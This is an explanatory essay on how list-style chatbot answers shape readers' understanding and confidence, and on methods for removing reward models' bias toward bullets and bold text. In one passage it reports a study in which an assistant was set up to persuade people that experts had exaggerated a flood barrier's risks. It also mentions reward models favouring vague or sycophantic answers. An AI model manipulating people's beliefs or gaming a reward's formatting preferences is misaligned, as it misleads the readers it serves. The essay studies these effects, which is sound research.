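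Researchers could compare lists and prose using the three versions of the rents explanation given earlier: the paragraph, the careful list that keeps the paragraph's connections, and the short list that drops them. Comparing only the paragraph with the short list would repeat a weakness of the case against bullet points, because the two differ in content as well as layout. Researchers should also record how much each reader already knows about housing, since McNamara and colleagues found opposite effects for informed and uninformed readers.

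Readers would rate their understanding, predict rent without the cap, and then rate their understanding again. Like the proposed test of models, this test would need nearly 400 cases per version, with each reader counting as one case. If readers of the careful list did as well as readers of the paragraph, but readers of the short list did worse, the cause would be the missing connections, not the bullets. Research on text organization makes this the more likely result for newcomers to a subject.

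## Effects on how confident readers are

A tidy answer could make readers too confident that it covers everything important, or too confident that it is right. The evidence for the first effect is fairly strong and goes back to the 1970s. When a diagram or list leaves out major causes, people, including experts, only partly account for what is missing. The evidence for the second comes from recent experiments with chatbots, in which longer answers and answers with explanations made people more confident whether or not the answers were right. Those experiments varied the answers' length or content, not their structure. Human participants made the judgments in all the experiments described below.

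### When a list leaves something out

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and each of those into more specific ones. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start, an experiment they retold in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The full tree had six main branches, each listing specific faults, and a seventh category called "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category caused.

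Two groups saw the tree with three of its six branches removed. Their instructions included a warning that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If they had noticed the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems".

| Category | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
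| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

With the first pruned tree, the share students assigned to "all other problems" should have risen six-fold, but it less than doubled. They gave most of the pruned branches' share to the branches they could see. A second study found the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

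The researchers then tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The 13 who saw the full tree put "all other problems" at 6%. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree put it at 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That may slightly understate the mechanics' sensitivity, since they moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved only 16%. But with so few mechanics, the difference could be due to chance.

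The "correct" figures come from the people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that the groups' estimates were inconsistent but not how often batteries really fail. The full tree may also have left things out.

The most worrying detail in a chatbot's list of reasons for rising rents is a closing warning such as "other factors may also play a role." It serves the same purpose as the instructions and the "all other problems" category, which corrected little of the error. But the habit of writing long lists helps here, because a list of ten causes omits fewer than a list of three. Someone who blames rising rents only on greedy landlords leaves out far more causes than a chatbot does.

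These experiments come closer to testing structure than any of the chatbot studies, because they changed how a problem was divided. But they changed which categories people saw, without testing whether it mattered if people read them as branches or as paragraphs. They also removed whole causes, whereas a falsely decomposed answer can name every cause and leave out how the causes combine. The task assumed that each delay had one cause, since the estimates had to add up to 100. The students therefore had no way to record a combination of causes, such as a weak battery that may start a car on a warm day but fail on a cold one.

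Experts sometimes overlook interactions. Slovic and colleagues describe the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the systems' control cables ran close together. If each system failed independently in one of every 100 emergencies, all five would fail together in one of every ten billion. A one-in-10,000 chance of a fire that disables all five would make that a million times more likely. Someone who multiplied accurate failure rates for the five systems would therefore be far too confident in the plant.

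### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares two possibilities,

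judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Describing a possibility in more detail, which the theory calls unpacking it, generally increases its support. "An accident" seems less likely than "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although both descriptions cover the same events.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50%. The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Their averages for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, although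 together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" in the short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

In the theory's terms, when the list was short, the two diagnoses on both lists had as much support as all other diagnoses combined. If the support for those two stayed the same, naming three alternatives multiplied the support for the rest by about 2.2 (69/31).

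The wording also affected decisions. The researchers described the same patient, who had lupus, a fever and a headache, to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

In studies by Redelmeier and colleagues, people overrated the outcome they were asked about only when its alternatives were several and unnamed. Some students estimated the chance that a heart attack patient would survive a hospital stay, and others estimated the chance that the patient would die. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. But when four groups of experienced doctors each judged a different one of four possible outcomes for the same patient, the averages added up to 164%.

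Another objection is that people may reasonably treat a list as information. If a mechanic draws a diagram with three branches, the customer can assume that those three matter most. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but the doctors in the 164% result knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they could infer nothing from being asked about one. With a chatbot, the assumption is often sound, because a model with knowledge of housing will usually mention the main causes. Giving less weight to unlisted causes is therefore partly reasonable, but it is an error when the model has left out a major one.

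Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the car experiment: people don't think of the missing causes, they assign them to a remaining branch, or they trust whoever drew the tree. They concluded that failing to think of the causes was a broad threat to people's estimates, and that uncertainty about where a cause belonged made the estimates worse.

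Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed instead that people begin by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. One way to write this is

estimate = w × equal share + (1 − w) × own belief

where w is the weight that the equal share keeps. Suppose a reader would otherwise credit regulation with 30% of the rise in rents, and w is 0.5. If regulation is one of four bullets, its equal share is 25% and the estimate is 27.5%. If the chatbot splits it into zoning, permits and parking rules, so that it fills three bullets out of six, the estimate becomes 40%. The way a model cuts up a problem could thus change how important a cause seems, even if the list leaves nothing out.

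A bias toward equal shares can't easily explain all of the fault-tree result. With equal shares, "all other problems" would get 25% in a pruned tree with four categories, but all three groups who saw such a tree gave it less. Forgetting probably also played a part. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. A newcomer to housing policy would presumably be more susceptible.

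The best recent replication tested this pull, not the fault trees. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argued that the wording of a question can set the number of categories people consider. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect in several of the original scenarios but not consistently in others, and it was weaker than before. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's replication database lists it as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly dependable, but the older studies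 may overstate how large it is with chatbots.

### Longer answers and confidence in the model

People can be badly overconfident even before a chatbot's answer has any effect on them. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time.

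In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's answer whether it is correct. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some groups saw difficult multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

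The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. For the trivia questions, they used the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Participants never saw these numbers.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who thought they knew the subject did no better. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and given one of each, they would have rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' own confidence.

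In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate in such comparisons was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence moderately favored no difference.

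This is good evidence about length, but the experiment did not vary structure. The result plausibly extends to lists, since structured answers also tend to be longer. Still, a bulleted answer could be shorter than the paragraph it replaces, and the length effect would then make readers less confident in it. The experiment also used short answers to questions with a single correct answer. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to longer answers to open-ended questions, such as why rents rose.

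People may be less overconfident overall in daily life than in this study. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected the accuracy they were used to would have been overconfident for that reason alone. All three models are also old now.

Steyvers and colleagues found that an explanation's stated certainty affected readers' confidence more than its length did. Confidence fell sharply when an explanation began with "I am not sure" instead of "I am sure". When they kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. So readers do notice expressed doubt, although raters' choices in several preference datasets discourage it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may make explanations too convincing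 for a reason like this, but they didn't compare models with and without it. They also suggest that a model that has already committed to an answer will tend to write whatever supports it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied reliance, meaning whether people adopt a model's answer as their own. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, and noticed that explanations, links to sources and contradictions affected how much people trusted it. They then gave 308 people prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta, and varied whether each answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links.

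Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Links also made people more likely to adopt right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to adopt wrong ones. People were more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation, links or both. The reduced interest in follow-up questions fits Nguyen's argument that a feeling of clarity can end an inquiry early, but the answer may instead have already covered what people wanted to ask.

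Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those less. The contradictions occurred naturally, so these explanations may have differed from the others in other ways too. This result is more relevant to lists than the other results are, because readers can spot a contradiction only by comparing statements. They may miss one between two bullets because they can read each bullet separately, whereas claims in a paragraph have to be connected. Alternatively, a list may make the contradictory claims easier to find and compare. The experiment varied whether an explanation was present, not how it was laid out, so it supports neither guess.

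Relying more on a model isn't always harmful. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. If the model is right nine times in ten, then over 100 answers they accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. If it is right half the time, they accept five more of each. Researchers need many wrong answers to measure overreliance, so a general increase in trust looks worse in their experiments than it would be with an accurate model.

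### A case where the plainest answers persuaded most

Making an answer longer and easier to read doesn't always make it more convincing. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in Britain about an invented city planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before answering both questions again.

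The arguments were the same for everyone. Some people got a warm assistant that used praise and emojis, and some got one that explained its points with analogies from their own work or hobbies. The neutral assistant without analogies lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the drop about seven points smaller, and so did analogies alone. An assistant with both was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral one, a difference that could be chance, whereas adding the two effects predicts a difference of about 14 points.

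Warm praise and analogies each made answers easier to read, and the analogies also added about 21 words, yet each on its own made the assistant less persuasive. This counts against the idea that longer or more readable answers are always more persuasive. It isn't strong evidence that length and readability have no effect, because they changed together with the praise and analogies. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and analogies were no longer statistically significant, but their interaction was.

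We can't tell from this experiment what effect structure had, because every version of the assistant answered with one sentence, three bullet points and a closing sentence. The format didn't stop people from changing their minds. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. The arguments might have had the same effect in any format. There was also no right answer about the budget, so losing confidence in the experts was not necessarily a mistake.

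### Confidence in each claim

Dividing an answer into parts has a clear advantage for calibration because a model can give a separate confidence level for each part. In an answer about rents, it might assign near certainty to the claim that employers hired thousands of people and much lower confidence to the claim that holiday lets mattered. A single confidence level for the whole answer would hide the difference.

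Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and another saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw individual words shaded according to the model's uncertainty when generating them.

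Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, although its purpose was to encourage caution. The single score and the diagram didn't increase agreement, and both made people less confident in their own answers. But people who saw the diagram did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

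This experiment did vary structure, but not in isolation, because the diagram, the single score and the shading also looked different and used scores from different methods. The scores could also be wrong, so a reader who stops checking because of a score may miss an error. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with good scores, because current methods often give high confidence to incorrect answers.

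Even accurate scores for separate claims don't tell readers how far to trust the whole answer. If an answer makes five claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59% if the errors are independent. It could be as high as 90% if the claims are either all right or all wrong, or as low as 50% if no two are ever wrong at once. A reader who sees "90%" beside every bullet may well assume the whole answer is 90% reliable. The scores also don't cover what the list leaves out, such as how hiring and zoning combined.

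## Ways to reduce unwarranted structure

Confidence scores and most remedies for excessive structure can't supply a connection that an answer leaves out. Researchers can remove nearly all of a reward model's preference for lists with little loss of accuracy, but this mainly affects layout. An answer about rents can have no bullets and still treat the hiring boom and the cap on building as separate causes. Training against vagueness and asking the model how the causes combine are more likely to improve the explanation itself.

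### A reward in two parts

The simplest way to stop a reward model from learning to favor lists is to delete every preference pair that contains a list. When Zhang and colleagues did this for both lists and bold text, they lost 57% of their pairs, and the resulting reward model was less accurate.

Their alternative keeps all the pairs but gives each answer two scores:

total reward = quality score + format score

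The total has to predict raters' choices in the usual way. A second penalty pushes any preference for formatting into the format score, which developers can then discard:

loss = ranking loss + λ × (|correlation of quality score with formatting| − correlation of format score with formatting)

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, and "formatting" means the number of list items or bold words in an answer. The researchers calculated the correlations across a batch of answers, separately for chosen and rejected ones, and set λ at 0.1 or 0.2. The part in brackets reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with lists and the format score has a perfect one. The absolute value matters because without it, training could lower the loss by making the quality score hostile to lists. (The paper names the format score as the one kept for testing. This is apparently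 a slip, since training ties that score to lists as closely as possible.)

The method worked well for lists alone, reducing the reward model's preference for the list version in edited pairs from 92.5% to 54%. Accuracy rose slightly in all four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better. The researchers had removed the benchmark pairs in which only one answer had lists or bold, so a preference for formatting could not affect the results much.

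Bold text was harder because fewer than 2% of answers contained any. Many batches had none, which made the correlations unstable. The first version of the method cut accuracy on chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs that contained bold, and skipping the extra penalty for batches without it, brought accuracy back to 98%.

A score with no correlation with lists isn't necessarily indifferent to them. Suppose answers with lists also tend to have better content. For their average score to equal that of prose answers,

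bonus for a list with the same content = −(average content quality of list answers − average content quality of prose answers)

If the list answers are half a point better in content, the quality score has to take half a point off every list. The opposite error is also possible because each batch mixes answers to different questions. A reward model can raise or lower all its scores for one question without changing how it ranks the answers, and these shifts could bring the overall correlation to zero while the model still favors lists. The 54% on edited pairs suggests that neither problem was serious here, but a developer using other data would have to rerun the test.

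The format score can also depend on the question, so it may include a sensible preference for numbered steps in a recipe as well as a misguided one for numbered causes. Discarding the score would then remove the sensible preference along with the misguided one.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward model to rank eight existing chatbots, not to train a new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. Those rankings don't show how many fewer lists a chatbot would write after training with the corrected reward model.

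### Making formatting hard to detect

Correlation measures only how closely a relationship follows a straight line. If a reward model gave high scores to answers with five bullets and low scores to answers with none or ten, the correlation could be zero even though the number of bullets mattered a great deal. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replaced it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their goal is

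maximise: I(predicted choice; question and answers) − λ × I(predicted choice; formatting)

where I is mutual information. Neither term is practical to calculate exactly. For the first, the researchers use a lower bound that amounts to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, they train a small classifier to guess how the two answers differ in formatting from the reward model's internal representation of them. The two networks take turns. The classifier gets better at guessing, and then the reward model changes its representation to make guessing harder. If even the best possible classifier could only guess at random, the scores could not depend on the formatting, because the reward model calculates them from that representation.

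The table compares the methods when applied to lists and bold together. The first two columns show how often the formatted version won in edited pairs, and the rest show accuracy on RewardBench.

| Method | List wins | Bold wins | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.5% | 89.0% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 52.5% | 49.0% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
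| Two-part reward | 53.0% | 50.5% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Mutual information | 52.0% | 51.2% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

All three corrections brought the preference for lists close to 50%, and the small differences between them could be chance. Mutual information did best on three parts of RewardBench but worse than the two-part reward on ordinary chat. However, Li and colleagues report exactly the same figures for the other three methods as Zhang and colleagues, so they apparently copied them instead of repeating the experiments. Li and colleagues also say they built their reward models on Llama 3.1 8B, while Zhang and colleagues used the older Llama 3 8B, so some of the gain may come from the newer model.

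The bias may also have been easy for both teams to reduce. Li and colleagues report that the training data for this comparison included planted pairs that differed only in formatting. Their experiment on length, which used ordinary preference data, had a more modest effect, lowering the correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.533 to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. When they used that reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B, its answers averaged 679 tokens, about a tenth shorter than the baseline's 754.

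These methods require someone to name the unwanted feature in advance and find a way to detect it. A program can count bullets, but it can't easily detect that an answer has left out an interaction between causes. So a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes bullets may still give a high score to a paragraph that treats five interacting causes as separate.

### Retraining on counterexamples

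Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by training them on pairs in which only the rejected answer has an unwanted feature. To make these, they took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Arena to keep the training data from shifting too far from normal conversation.

Disagreement with humans fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

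The vagueness result is the most promising one here for the content of answers. A reward model that no longer favors answers listing eight labelled topics with a phrase on each could lead the policy to cover fewer topics in more depth. That would leave room to explain how causes combine, though a specific answer can still treat them as separate. However, the researchers did not train a policy with the corrected reward models in their main experiments.

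The counterexamples for structure could teach a reward model that structure is a sign of a bad answer. GPT-4o added the structure to answers that raters had already rejected, so the structured answer is the worse one in every new pair. Zhang and colleagues' reward model learned in a similar way, from planted pairs, that lists were a sign of a good answer. A fairer set would include questions where the structured answer is better, such as a request for a recipe.

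Developers could use the same technique to target interactions. They could train on the two rent lists suggested earlier as a test, marking the list that mentions the interaction as preferred over the one that adds a sixth cause. They would also need pairs from problems where the causes really do add up, with an invented interaction in the rejected answer. Otherwise, the reward model might learn to reward phrases like "only matters when".

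### If people want lists

Disagreement about structure rose by about five pairs in every 100, which could partly be chance. But a rise is what one would expect, since the original reward models already chose structured answers as often as people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the rise an overcorrection.

Zhang and colleagues consider a reward model unbiased if it picks the list version about half the time. A model that met this standard by choosing at random would contradict the human majority on half of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, which Bharadwaj's team would consider a serious failure. The two teams disagree about whether people's liking for structure is a bias to remove or a preference to respect.

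Developers have good reason to respect readers' preference for structure when it affects only the layout. If two answers have the same content and most readers prefer the one with bullets, it's hard to see who benefits from the other. Headings also help many people remember what they read. Developers who withhold them may just be imposing their own preference for prose.

The case is weaker when the list leaves out something the reader needs. Someone who asks why rents rose presumably wants to know what would bring them down. In the invented city, lifting the cap during the boom would lower rent by 10, but a reader who adds up the separate effects would expect a drop of only 1. A rater who chose the list without knowing this liked its form, and perhaps its brevity, but didn't agree to be misled. So the reason to override the rater's choice is that the list doesn't serve the reader's own goal,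 and this holds whether or not prose is better than bullets.

This rarely justifies withholding a list. A list of full sentences can include the interaction, and a user who asks for bullets should normally get them. The choice is harder when a reader would prefer the short version even after learning what it omits, perhaps because they only want to know whether to renew a lease. A long explanation would waste their time. But a chatbot usually can't tell which kind of reader it has, and one sentence about the cap and the boom takes either kind very little time to read.

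Training for the average rater can also be unfair. If most raters mildly prefer lists, it can lead a model to give lists to nearly everyone, including the estimated 18% of raters who prefer paragraphs. This is a reason to let people choose the format, since imposing paragraphs on everyone would be unfair in the same way.

### Developers' rules about style

Developers can also tell a finished model how to write. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and an earlier version included default formatting guidance in a section called "Use appropriate style". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the goal was "clarity and usability", whether an answer used "neat bullet points", code or speech. A short list of causes can meet that goal while leaving out how the causes combine.

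On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty, care and avoiding harm. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version drops most of the style rules. The release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes this as retiring "most detailed style guidance". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision as a whole by the need for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

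A model with good judgment would handle this problem better than one following a fixed rule. "Use paragraphs for explanations" would be wrong for the benefits of exercise, as would "use bullets for clarity" for many questions about rents. But preference training helps form a model's judgment about style, so removing written rules could give raters' tastes more influence. Listing causes with separate shares of the blame when they acted together is also arguably a question of honesty, regardless of the Spec's guidance on bullets.

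OpenAI has also changed the style of particular models. In the May 28 entry of its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it promised that GPT-5.5 Instant would give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", but it included no figures. It removed the model from ChatGPT in October. On October 29, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-6 in Chat, mainly for free and lower-priced accounts, that makes answers more concise and less flattering, but the announcement doesn't mention bullets.

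Shorter, plainer answers don't necessarily explain more about how the parts of a problem interact. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March was meant to cut unnecessary "caveats" as well as "overly declarative phrasing". Removing empty hedges would be an improvement, but training that discourages caveats in general might also remove qualifications that describe an interaction, such as "the cap only matters when there is a boom". Findeis and colleagues' comparison suggests that OpenAI's chat models gave less structured answers after GPT-5, but it can't show whether this was due to a style rule, new training data or something else, or whether the models' explanations included more interactions or fewer.

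Simple instructions clearly can control layout, as Freeburg's request for flowing paragraphs showed.

### Why paragraphs don't restore what a list left out

Suppose an answer has two bullets, "Hiring: employers added thousands of jobs" and "Zoning: the city capped new building." A rewriter could turn them into "Employers added thousands of jobs. The city also capped new building." Both versions are true whether the effects simply add up to a rent of 13 or, as in the invented city, rent reaches 22.

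Someone with only the bullets could not tell which city they described, and would have to leave the connection out or make one up. Processing something can't add information about its source. Li and colleagues also use this principle, known as the data processing inequality, to argue for their method.

A language model might add a correct connection based on what it already knows about housing. It might also add an unchecked causal link, such as "which meant that", because the sentence reads better that way.

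Asking a model for paragraphs before it answers could work better than converting a finished list, because writing connected sentences might lead the model to work out the connections. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same questions under three conditions: no guidance on style, a request for paragraphs, and a request to explain, in any format, how the causes affect one another. They could then count the real and invented interactions in the answers, as in the direct test proposed earlier, while holding length constant. If the request for an explanation did better than no guidance but the request for paragraphs did not, developers would know not to rely on a formatting rule.

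### Questions and settings for readers

A reader who already has a list of causes can ask the model what would have happened without one of them. This requires a more definite answer than "Do these factors interact?", to which a model that tends to agree with users can simply answer yes. The table shows how this could work for the invented city.

| Follow-up question | Good answer |
|---|---|
| What would rent have been with the boom but no cap? | 12, instead of 22 |
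| What would it have been with the cap but no boom? | 11, instead of 22 |
| Did the boom matter more because of the cap? | Yes. It added 2 without the cap and 11 with it |
| What major cause does the list leave out? | A specific cause, or none if the list is complete |

A real question may involve five causes, which have 32 possible combinations, so it makes sense to ask about only the two or three that seem most important. A model may also have no data on what rents would have been without the cap, so any exact figure it gives could be invented. The reader can instead ask for the direction of the effect and the evidence for it, such as a comparison with a similar city that had the hiring boom but allowed more building.

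The question about omissions should ask for a specific cause. A general warning corrected little of people's error in the fault-tree experiments, whereas naming particular diagnoses changed doctors' estimates considerably. Naming a cause could also make it seem more important than it is, so the reader should ask how much it mattered.

Prompting can sometimes improve the reasoning itself. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, reasoned better when prompted to write out a causal graph. But when Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, it asked them at the wrong times. A standing instruction to mention interactions could have a similar effect, and a model might even invent interactions when asked about the benefits of exercise. Any test of such a prompt should therefore include problems whose parts really are separate.

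Settings are better suited to differences in taste. OpenAI describes a personalization menu in ChatGPT where users can choose a base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emojis. Developers could handle lists in a similar way by keeping the format score that Zhang and colleagues discard and giving each user a weight for it:

reward for this user = quality score + w × format score

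A format weight of 1 would reproduce the average rater's taste, a weight of 0 would ignore format, and a negative weight would suit someone who prefers paragraphs. The quality score would be the same for everyone, so a user who turned lists off would still be asking for the same account of the problem. One weight per person is still too crude, since the same person may want numbered steps for a recipe and paragraphs for a question about rents.

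An interface could also show the connections, like the graphs that saved students time in Parulekar and colleagues' experiment. For the rents question, a chatbot could list the causes above a small table showing the rent for each combination of boom and cap. The model would have to work out those four figures first. A button that only switched the same answer between bullets and paragraphs would not require that.
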